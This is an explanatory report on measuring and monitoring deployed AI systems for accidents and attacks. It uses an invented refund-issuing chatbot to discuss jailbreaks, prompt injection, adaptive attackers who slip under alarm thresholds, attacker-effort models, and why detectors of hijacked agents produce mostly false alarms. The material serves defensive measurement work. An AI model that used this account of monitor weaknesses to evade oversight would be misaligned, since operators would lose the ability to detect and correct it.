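# Monitoring deployed AI systems for accidents and attacks: shared metrics and their limits

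## Accidents, attacks and what it means to monitor a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real work, such as a chatbot that answers customers, a model that reads X-rays or software that steers a car. These systems can do harm by failing on their own, as when a model invents a company policy and acts on it, or because someone deliberately makes them fail. Organisations that run AI systems have reason to watch for both, and they can draw on two older fields, functional safety and information security. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, such as a valve that shuts when pressure rises. Information security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. Each field has its own measurements, but an organisation with one AI system might well prefer a single set for everything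 that can go wrong with it.

An invented example shows why that is hard. A retailer uses a language model as a customer-service agent, which handles one million conversations a month and can look up orders and issue refunds without staff approval. Its one flaw is that a certain rare wording leads it to issue a refund the retailer does not owe. Ordinary customers use that wording about once in a million conversations, so the retailer can expect roughly one wrongful refund a month. Someone who knows the wording can use it every time. The example builds on a remark in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) that an attacker may be able to exploit at will a failure that occurs by chance once in a million times.

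### Accident, attack and misuse

An accident is harm or failure that nobody intended. If a customer asking about a late parcel happens to use the rare wording and the agent pays out, that is an accident, even if the customer keeps the money.

An attack is a deliberate attempt, successful or not, to make a system fail, leak information or do what its operator forbids. Two kinds are common with language models. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to defences and monitoring. For example, if the retailer blocks the rare wording, she looks for another, and if it flags refunds above £100, she asks for £95.

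Misuse is deliberate use of a working system for a harmful purpose. A customer who lies about a parcel that arrived intact, and collects a refund that the rules would allow if his account were true, has misused the agent without making it malfunction. Misuse often begins with an attack, though, because developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests. As Qi and colleagues point out, a determined person is unlikely to send such a request in plain form. He first tries to overcome the model's refusals.

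Some people feed a chatbot provocative input out of curiosity or for amusement, and Qi and colleagues treat them as a grey area between accident and attack. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had led it to post offensive messages. A user who coaxes a bot into swearing, just to see whether it will, meets the definition of an attacker because he tried to produce a result that the operator forbids. But he does not want money and will probably not return with a better method, so a defence designed for a determined opponent is poorly suited to him. If another user repeats an odd phrase with no thought of what the bot will do with it, the resulting failure is an accident. Both users, and a professional fraudster, could type exactly the same words. The most workable test for counting such cases is whether the user was trying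 to get a forbidden result, whatever the motive. If not, the failure counts as an accident.

### Safety and security as two traditions

The words accident and attack are easier to use across sources than safety and security, because they name the event and how it came about. Many engineers call accidents a safety matter and attacks a security matter, but usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and reserves security for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. In a Royal Society (2026) article on AI for safety-critical systems, security means withstanding disturbances "malicious or inadvertent". Within a few pages, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues,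 2025) separates safety from security, then uses safety to cover bad outcomes of either origin, and finally treats the two terms as interchangeable.

Still, the loose vocabulary comes from two real traditions, safety engineering and cyber security. McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, dates the first to the 1950s and the second to the 1960s, and finds that they remain poorly integrated even though people have long known that they interact. Qi and colleagues compare what the two disciplines protect, their threat models, how they frame the problem, and how they are governed.

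Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Security work tries to protect the system from people who would damage or exploit it, for example by corrupting its training data. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on the Chinese word for both safety and security, credits Bloomfield and Rushby with a short form of this distinction, based on whether the system harms its environment or the environment harms the system.

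The difference shows up in a dispute over jailbreaks. Critics have called them unimportant because the bomb-making instructions they extract are naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues answer that, from a security point of view, the guardrail is a property the system should maintain, so breaking it is a failure even if the resulting text is useless. If someone jailbreaks the refund agent and gets it to print a rude but harmless poem, a count of broken safeguards goes up by one while a count of harms stays at zero, so the retailer has to decide which count to keep. Some events are both security and safety failures, as when an attacker compromises the system and it then harms customers. Protective features can also enable attacks, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* gives emergency maintenance passwords as an example.

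A **threat model** is an account of who or what could cause a failure, and by what means. Safety work has mostly assumed that no opponent is present, while security work assumes one. Qi and colleagues apply this distinction to the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. The training reduces accidental harm, but jailbreaks easily get round it. That doesn't make it worthless, though people sometimes cite jailbreaks as proof that it is. Qi and colleagues recommend judging such measures separately with and without an adversary. A single grade would hide that the training works in one setting and fails in the other.

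Safety engineers can often estimate the chance of an accident from past data, but security engineers plan for the worst case because attackers keep changing what they do.

**Governance and liability.** *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, separates attacks from unintended failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. Aviation similarly uses people with different expertise to maintain aircraft and screen passengers. But when the two are handled separately, one can be neglected. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk-management framework for medical devices, yet Qi and colleagues recount that it still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity explicitly. The cause of a failure can also matter in court, so an organisation may later need a record of the cause as well as the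 harm. A US company that released a model without guardrails could be liable for the harm that followed. If it had followed best practice and users bypassed the guardrails, a court might find that the causal link to the company no longer held.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent alone. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or deployment conditions. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and it always involves an asset worth protecting, an adversary and a vulnerability. Qi and colleagues treat intent as one dimension among several and ask first whether the harm is done to the system or by it. If an attacker takes over the refund agent and customers lose money, the two accounts classify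 the case differently. For Qi and colleagues, the takeover is a security failure and the loss to customers is a safety matter. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, the whole episode should belong to security because someone intended it, although they themselves call the crash of a hijacked car a safety failure.

They also divide "misuse" into safety misuse, such as a patient relying on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, and security misuse, such as a prompt injection. In the terms defined above, the wrong advice is an accident and the injection is an attack.

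Intent is a clear criterion in theory but hard to apply in monitoring, because a log records what a user typed and not why. An analogy from Lin and colleagues illustrates the measurement problem. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise garbles the message, the checksum no longer matches and Bob notices. But an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum, so Bob sees nothing wrong. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key. Suppose Bob keeps a monthly count of mismatches. With checksums, the count is a good measure of noise but tells him nothing about a competent forger. If Alice switches to authentication codes, the count includes both forgery and noise, because noise breaks the code too, and Bob can't tell from a mismatch alone which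 one caused it.

### Monitoring and its vocabulary

ISO, the international standards body, defines monitoring as determining the status of a system, a process or an activity. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Monitoring* takes this wording from a 2018 standard on health and safety at work, and the accompanying note lists it among the core definitions for all of ISO's management-system standards. A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to set objectives and check whether it meets them. ISO also publishes such standards for information security, so people who monitor injuries share this definition with people who monitor intrusions, although they count different things.

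*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring to include any type of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is in at least partial working operation. It separates functionality monitoring from security monitoring but acknowledges that its categories overlap. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines system monitoring more narrowly, as the inspection of systems while they are running. NIST's broader definition is useful here because the retailer can learn how often its agent errs by watching traffic, but will probably have to pay people to attack the agent to learn how well it resists attack. A definition limited to watching would exclude that exercise.

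The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the overview standard for information security, defines measurement as the process of determining a value, and IADC's *Measurement* still quotes that edition. Security definitions like this one should be cited with a date, because the new edition dropped 65 definitions and kept 12, according to ISO27001security's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026).

A metric is a quantity that someone measures by a stated procedure, such as wrongful refunds per million conversations. The procedure matters as much as the name, because two teams could report results under the same name after measuring them differently. If the retailer's reviewers read a random 1,000 conversations a month, they will come across the agent's flaw about once in 80 years. If they instead check every refund against the order records, they might find it in the first month or two.

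The million conversations are the exposure, the amount of use over which someone counts events. For a car, it would be hours or miles. Exposure is easy to state for accidents but harder for attacks, because the natural unit is the attempt and the retailer does not know how many attempts it receives. Testers know how many attempts they make, so they can report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve their goal for a stated attacker and number of attempts.

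A metric becomes an indicator when someone reads it as a sign of something not directly observed. If the agent refuses 3,000 refund requests in a normal month and 9,000 this month, the number of refusals is a metric. A manager who takes the rise to mean that somebody is probing the agent is using it as an indicator, and she may be wrong, since a faulty batch of kettles would cause the same rise. Refusals would be a leading indicator, which appears before harm, while confirmed wrongful refunds are a lagging indicator, which counts harm that has already happened.

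### Three meanings of "shared metric"

A shared metric is one that an organisation uses to judge how vulnerable it is to both accidents and attacks. People who want one may mean any of three things by it.

They may want a single number that covers both risks. For the retailer, this would be all wrongful refunds per million conversations, whatever the cause. Numbers like this already exist. The OECD's draft definition of an AI incident, which techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024) summarises, covers the development, use and malfunction of AI systems, so a count of incidents under it mixes accidents with attacks and misuse. Suppose the retailer's figure is 1 in March, and in April a fraudster learns the rare wording and uses it in 400 conversations. April's figure is about 401. It accurately records the losses, but March's figure was almost useless as a guide to what could happen in April.

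Or they may want **a common scale**, the same quantity measured under ordinary and under hostile conditions. The share of conversations that end in a wrongful refund is about 0.0001% in normal traffic and close to 100% for testers who know the wording. The two results are comparable, and the gap between them is useful to know. But the hostile figure means little without a description of the attacker, because testers who do not know the wording could easily try fifty prompts and score zero. A test labelled "red-teaming" also may not measure resistance to attack. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) contrasts two uses of the term. In cybersecurity, red-teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond. In work on language models, it explores what harm a model might do and does not measure the model's readiness to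 resist adversarial inputs.

The most modest version is **a common procedure** for separate numbers. The retailer keeps one set of logs, one team of reviewers and one route for raising the alarm, but reports the accident rate and the attack success rate separately, each with its own threshold. Lin and colleagues recommend something similar, real-time monitoring that detects both dangerous anomalies and signs of compromise, but they do not propose a metric that combines the two. Even with separate numbers, one review schedule may not suit both. A monthly review may be adequate for an error that develops slowly, but the fraudster could get through all 400 conversations in an afternoon.

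A retailer could find that one procedure works well for both accidents and attacks and still be badly misled by a single rate that combines them. A standard that asks for a single review process is therefore no evidence that a combined rate would work.

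## Theory: measuring chance failure and deliberate attack

An accident rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure in which they occurred. Suppose the retailer with the refund agent checks every refund against its order records for a year and finds 12 that it did not owe in 12 million conversations. Its best estimate is one per million conversations, but 12 is a small count, and chance could easily have made it 8 or 17. If the failures occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 1.75 per million, and a longer record would narrow it. The safety integrity levels used in functional safety are ranges of failure probabilities, which are broadly similar to accident rates.

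### What a clean record can show

Dividing failures by exposure is misleading when there have been no failures, because it gives a rate of zero even though failure is still possible. Surgeons faced this problem when they began reporting series of keyhole operations without any deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out that after n operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

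The derivation is short. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would produce a run with no failures less than 5% of the time, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper limit. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for n above 30. At n = 30, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

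Under this rule, a small sample can establish little about the refund agent. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no wrongful refund, the upper limit is 3 per 1,000, so there could still be 3,000 wrongful refunds a month. If the retailer checks every refund for a month and finds nothing wrong, the limit falls to 3 a month. Even then the result may be luck, because an agent that fails on average once in a million conversations has a 37% chance of a clean month and a 5% chance of a clean quarter.

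The estimated rate and the upper limit apply to future use only if customers keep using each wording about as often as before and the agent stays the same. Ordinary changes can violate these conditions, as when more people return gifts in January, but the retailer can usually predict such changes and start a new count.

Recent work applies similar reasoning to failures too rare to test for directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the chance that each of a set of test queries will make a model behave in an unwanted way, then extrapolates from the highest values to deployments of billions of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a related forecast with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose chance of a harmful answer is no higher than a threshold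 τ. If future queries come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one of the next n exceeds the threshold is 1 − F(τ)^n.

That paper's test used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, or 7,725 paraphrases. Estimates from 30% of them gave a reliable forecast for the other 70%. But both groups came from the same pool, so the test supports the method only for future queries that resemble past ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* states the same assumption explicitly and expresses the hope that it holds for many kinds of risk. Both methods concern the worst query that ordinary use is likely to produce, which may be much milder than the worst query someone could write on purpose.

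### Average risk and worst-case risk

An attacker breaks the assumption because she chooses what the system receives. If someone who knows the refund agent's rare wording uses it 200 times a day, the agent issues 6,000 wrongful refunds in a 30-day month instead of about one. Only the share of conversations that contain the wording has changed, from 0.0001% to about 0.6%.

Two formulas show how chance failure differs from deliberate attack. Let x be an input, such as a customer's message, and let L(x) be the expected loss when the system receives x. D(x) is the share of ordinary traffic that consists of x, and A is the set of inputs that an attacker can send.

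Average risk = Σ D(x) × L(x), summed over all inputs x

Worst-case risk = max L(x), over all inputs x in A

If the loss is the number of wrongful refunds per conversation, the agent's average risk is 0.000001 and its worst-case risk is 1. The average is low because the wording is rare, but the worst-case risk would be 1 however rare the wording was.

Developers can train a model against either quantity. Qi and colleagues describe ordinary refusal training as an attempt to minimise average risk, because the developer collects a large set of forbidden requests and trains the model to do well on that fixed set. Adversarial training instead pits the model against the most damaging inputs that an attack algorithm can find. The developer is then trying to solve a minimax problem, that is, to make the maximum loss as small as possible:

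min over θ of [max over x in A of L(θ, x)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable settings. Qi and colleagues add that a single successful adaptive attack can largely discredit a security defence, whereas researchers don't dismiss a safety measure because of one accident.

Worst-case risk is a sound basis for design. If the retailer caps unapproved refunds at £50, it limits the worst loss from any single conversation even though the flaw remains. Worst-case risk is less useful as a metric to track from month to month. Suppose the retailer's engineers find and fix nine flaws out of ten. The worst case is still one wrongful refund per conversation, although an attacker may now have to search much longer to find a flaw. To see that improvement, the retailer needs a measure that accounts for how much an attacker can do.

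### Repeated attempts

The simplest such measure counts attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. It reaches 95% after about 300 attempts, or 3/p. This is the rule of three rearranged, so the same calculation applies to a tester trying to rule out a failure and an attacker trying to cause one.

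The retailer has to get p for this formula from a test in which people attack the agent, not from its accident rate. If p were the accident rate of one in a million, an attacker would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of success. That would be true of someone who typed ordinary customer messages at random, but a fraudster tries messages that she thinks might work, so her p could be thousands of times higher.

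Even a correct p may mislead, because attempts are often not independent. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of an attacker who guesses passwords and never repeats a failed guess. If there are 100 possible passwords, her first guess has a 1% chance, but each failure improves the odds of the next guess, and she is certain to succeed by the hundredth. In other cases, repetition helps less than the formula predicts. If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating a failed prompt will never work. Or half the systems under attack may be immune while attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time, so the average is still 1%.

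| Situation, each with a 1% chance on the first attempt | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 10% | 63% |
| 100 possible passwords, no guess repeated | 10% | 100% |
| Half the systems immune, half with a 2% chance per attempt | 9% | 43% |
| One prompt resent to a system that never varies its answer | 1% | 1% |

A single-attempt success rate of 1% is therefore compatible with almost any overall success rate after 100 attempts. To measure what a persistent attacker can achieve, testers should let her make repeated attempts. Defenders can also make attempts depend on one another. If the retailer closes an account after five suspicious requests, the attacker can't make attempts 6 to 100 unless she opens another account.

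### Effort in place of time

Counting attempted attacks gives a quick guess the same weight as a week of research. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead. When they wrote, organisations rated computer security using schemes such as the Orange Book, a set of US Department of Defense criteria whose levels reflected the safeguards designers had built in. Littlewood and colleagues argued that such ratings could not show how a system would fare under attack, or even that a higher-rated system was more secure in use.

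They modelled their approach on reliability engineering, in which the basic quantity is the time to the next failure. Most of its concepts have a fairly natural counterpart in security. A breach corresponds to a failure, a vulnerability to a fault, and attackers and ordinary users together to the conditions of use. Finding a counterpart for time was harder, because a badly protected system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. An attacker may also do most of the work elsewhere, such as by practising on another system, and bribing an employee takes almost no time.

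Effort was meant to cover all of this, including money, hours, skill and experience. If E is the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, the security of the system is the function

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the chance that it withstands an attack of effort e. An organisation could then report the mean effort to the next breach, as an engineer reports the mean time to failure.

Littlewood and colleagues thought that ordinary reliability methods could handle accidental breaches, whose rate is measured over time. The rate of deliberate breaches is measured over attackers' effort, so a shared metric that combines the two also requires knowing how much effort attackers spend per month. Suppose paid testers need 40 hours on average to discover the refund agent's rare wording, with the same chance of discovery in every hour. If fraudsters spend 10 hours a month on the agent, the chance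 that one of them finds the wording in a given month is 1 − e^(−10/40), or 22%. If they spend 400 hours, discovery is practically certain. The retailer can pay testers to estimate the 40 hours, but it can only guess how many hours fraudsters spend.

The fraudster also needs to spend the 40 hours only once. After that, she can collect her 6,000 refunds a month with hardly any further effort. Littlewood and colleagues noted that some vulnerabilities, once breached, allow many more breaches with little effort. Mean effort to the first breach is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss that follows.

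They were also unsure whether the chance of a breach per unit of effort stays constant. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which would make the chance fall, but they also learn from failed attempts, which would make it rise. These effects might cancel out, or the attacker might never succeed however much effort she made. Reliability engineers can often assume a stable pattern of use, but an attacker's methods change as she drops those that have failed and invents others that neither she nor the owner had thought of at the start.

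Littlewood and colleagues also questioned whether the effort of different attackers can simply be added together. If attackers are alike, act independently and have a constant chance of success, only their total effort matters, so a thousand people who each spend an hour would be as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. That seems doubtful for the refund agent, since a thousand bored customers would mostly try the same few tricks.

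### Experiments on effort, and what came of them

Several of the same researchers then tried to collect data. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, invited computer engineering students in Sweden to attack a university network of 22 workstations that others were using as normal. Thirteen students took part over seven weeks and filed 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches. About two-thirds of the methods were standard ones, such as running a password-guessing program. The most common was to restart a workstation in a mode that gave the user full control of it, which worked for all nine students who tried it.

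For a monitoring team, the most relevant finding of this pilot experiment is that attacks and breaches were hard to count. Some students who restarted a workstation and took over the central server reported one attack and one breach, while others reported two of each for the same actions. Some described an attack they were planning but never said whether they had carried it out. Olovsson and colleagues concluded that the totals were not particularly meaningful in themselves. The students were cooperative and had instructions and report forms, so a company that has only its logs can expect more trouble deciding what counts as one attempt.

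Later work had more encouraging results. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, the attacker rarely succeeds. *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), an earlier account of the same hypothesis, attributes any breach in this phase mostly to luck. In the standard phase, the attacker uses known methods and succeeds much more often. In the third phase, she has run out of known methods and has to innovate, so her chance of success falls again.

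Within the standard phase, the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same no matter how long ago the last one happened. Component failures often follow the same pattern, so Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that traditional reliability methods could apply to breaches. If so, a security team could estimate a breach rate much as the retailer estimates its accident rate.

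However, the result covers only one of the three phases, the one in which attackers use methods that the defender could also have looked up. Adaptive attackers matter most once they move on to innovation, where the constant rate no longer holds. The participants in the 1996 experiment were also undergraduates invited to attack a system, and they had less to gain or lose than a criminal would.

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, later modelled the expected time an attacker needs to compromise a component, given the attacker's skill and the component's known vulnerabilities. They used the model to estimate how much a set of improvements would reduce risk in an industrial control system. The model does not take as input vulnerabilities that only the attacker knows about.

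*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed a large part of the work on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008 and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from computer science, economics and reliability theory, but it was uncertain which of their results held for systems in operation. A security team should therefore not quote a mean effort to breach as confidently as an engineer quotes a mean time to failure, though this criticism does not show that effort is the wrong variable.

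Effort has nevertheless returned as a measure in safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that the expected large-scale harm from misuse of an AI assistant stays below a threshold. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer plots how many requests each member gets fulfilled against the time spent. The developer adjusts these curves for separately assessed safeguards, such as account bans, and extrapolates them into a smooth trend. Littlewood and colleagues had suggested essentially the same plot, of breaches against effort, in 1993.

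The curve is a better basis for decisions than a single success rate because it shows how much an attacker would gain from a second or a tenth hour of work. But expected harm also depends on how many people will try and how long they will keep at it, which remains hard to estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for managing the risks of artificial general intelligence, says that red teaming can quantify how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

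The same plan gives the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers can. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it makes the red team's hours harder to interpret, since ten hours with inside help may correspond to fifty or five hundred without it.

### Noise and the nearest error

So far, accidents and attacks have needed different measurements. The best theoretical argument for a shared metric comes from image recognition, where a model's error rate under random noise can indicate how small a change an attacker needs to make. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) studies image classifiers, which assign a label such as "panda" or "submarine" to a picture. A classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers. Noise changes every number by a small random amount,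 as a poor camera might. An attacker chooses the changes deliberately, looking for the smallest change to the picture that produces a wrong label.

Ford and colleagues begin with a linear model, in which a flat boundary separates the pictures that the model labels correctly from those it gets wrong. Let d be the distance from a clean picture to that boundary. The noise on each number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference, so only the part of the noise that points straight towards it matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ. The noisy picture gets a wrong label when this one component exceeds d. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives:

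d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy version lies 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the original. The attacker can therefore cause an error with a change about 24 times smaller than the random noise that causes one in 1% of cases.

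For an error rate of one in a million, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −4.75 and the distance is 0.48. The error rate in noise is now 10,000 times lower, but the attacker's change only has to be twice as large, which is still about 12 times smaller than typical noise. So even where the link between the two risks is exact, a model that rarely fails by accident can still be poorly defended against attack.

Real classifiers do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested several neural networks on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection. For each picture, they found the level of noise that produced 1% errors, then used an attack algorithm to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. They also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model gets a share μ of noisy pictures wrong,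 with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ). Whatever its design, a model can raise this limit at a given noise level only by making fewer errors in noise.

The link was also useful in practice. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. They had seemed to work because they stopped standard attack algorithms from finding errors without removing them. None of the defences improved performance in noise. Since adding noise is much easier than searching for the best attack, a noise test could have raised suspicion early.

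The theorem guarantees that errors lie nearby when the error rate in noise is high, but it does not guarantee that they are far away when the rate is low. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The linear formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one reasonably close to that, at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

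Improving one kind of robustness can also weaken the other. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 model more resistant to small deliberate changes and to many kinds of random corruption, but less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 86% for an ordinarily trained model. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained model resisted small attacks but scored 78% in Gaussian noise, where an ordinary model scored 97%. Ford and colleagues explain that the MNIST model violates the assumption of a roughly flat boundary. A team that tracked only resistance to attack would have recorded an improvement in both cases and missed the new weakness to ordinary disturbances.

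This result applies even less directly to a system such as the refund agent. The formula uses the error rate under artificial noise, whose distribution the tester knows and controls, rather than the rate of accidents in real traffic. It also covers only an attacker who makes small changes to one picture, whereas a fraudster may write whatever she likes. Distance does not measure the effort an attack takes, since a nearby error may be hard to find and a distant one may be posted on a public forum. The retailer could still rephrase ordinary refund requests at random and count how often the agent pays out wrongly. A high count would be a good reason to worry about attacks, but without a suitable measure of distance between sentences, the retailer could not use the formula to calculate how close the nearest exploitable wording is.

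## Theory: telling accident from attack in monitoring data

Suppose the retailer buys a detector that scans every conversation with its refund agent and raises an alarm when one looks hostile. In tests, the detector flagged 99% of hostile conversations and 1% of ordinary ones. In a month with a million conversations, 100 of them hostile, it will raise 99 true alarms and about 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be for attacks.

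### Rare attacks and false alarms

The base rate is the share of all events that are of the kind a detector looks for, which is 1 in 10,000 here. Let π be the base rate, d the share of hostile conversations that the detector flags and f the share of ordinary ones that it flags. Bayes' theorem then gives the precision, which is the share of alarms that are true:

precision = π × d / [π × d + (1 − π) × f]

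When π is very small, the share of alarms that are true depends mainly on the false-alarm rate f. A detector that caught every hostile conversation would add only one true alarm a month. To make half the alarms true, the retailer would have to cut f from 1% to about 0.01%.

An equally accurate detector could work well for a common fault. If the agent misreads delivery dates in 5% of conversations, the detector would raise 49,500 true alarms and 9,500 false ones, a precision of 84%. A shared detector for both problems would also have a precision of 84%, but only about one alarm in 600 would come from an attack. The retailer should therefore calculate precision separately for each cause.

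*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to a small computer network. It assumes a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and about 58% if it caught 70% of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real even if it caught every intrusion. Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but research in power stations and other plants suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

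Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment. One of them gave a hijacked session a higher score than a clean one in about 88% of random pairs. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would fall to 0.4%.

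Precision also depended on the type of clean session. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when all the clean sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were harmless but hard to tell from attacks. One detector that read the full text raised no false alarms, but Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to wording that the benchmark's generator left in the data. In eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. An operator who expects far fewer attacks would need to recalculate the precision figures from such tests before using them.

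*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can recognise unethical behaviour before it is complete, does set a base rate, of 8%. It counts a monitor as useful if it misses no more than 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. None of the models it evaluated met both conditions, even though the 70% target is easier to meet at a base rate of 8% than at the refund agent's 0.01%.

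Besides adjusting for the base rate, the retailer needs a false-alarm rate that holds for its own customers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a detector of machine-written text, with its threshold set to give 1% false alarms on benchmark text. On real web pages from before the GPT-3.5 models, the false-alarm rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. At 4.5%, the refund detector would raise about 45,000 false alarms a month. The retailer could measure its own rate by running the detector on a sample of conversations that staff have already confirmed as ordinary.

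### Alarms based on counts

Another approach is to count harmful outcomes and raise an alarm when there are too many. Suppose ordinary use produces an average of one wrongful refund a month, and the alarm sounds when the monthly count reaches five. If refunds occur independently at an average of λ a month, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of an alarm is:

P(5 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

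With λ = 1, the alarm sounds falsely in 0.4% of months. If a new problem adds two wrongful refunds a month, λ rises to 3 and the alarm sounds in about 18% of months. This probability is the alarm's power, the chance of detecting a real change of that size. If the excess continues for a year, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.815¹², or 91%.

A lower threshold finds the problem sooner but causes more false alarms. Statisticians describe this trade-off with the average run length, which is the mean time until an alarm sounds. *Exact Average Run Lengths for Monitoring Poisson Counts* (Cox, 2015) explains that a chart for monitoring rare health events needs an acceptable run length both when nothing has changed and when something has. The paper covers simple monthly thresholds and cumulative sums, which carry evidence over from one month to the next. To use a cumulative sum, the retailer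 could keep a running total, adding each month's wrongful refunds, subtracting two, and setting the total to zero if the result is negative.

| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect two extra refunds a month |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more in a month | 1 year | 1.7 months |
| Four or more in a month | 4.4 years | 2.8 months |
| Five or more in a month | 23 years | 5.4 months |
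| Running total reaches four | 45 years | 4.4 months |

The running total does better than the threshold of five on both measures, because several slightly bad months together can trigger it. Both rules need exact Poisson calculations when events are this rare. According to Quality Digest, traditional count charts rely on an approximation that works best with an expected count of at least four to six.

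None of these rules identifies the cause. The agent might pay five wrongful refunds in a month because of a faulty software update or because a fraudster has found the flaw. The count might also have risen because the agent handled five times as many conversations, so the retailer should compare it with the number of conversations before looking for either cause.

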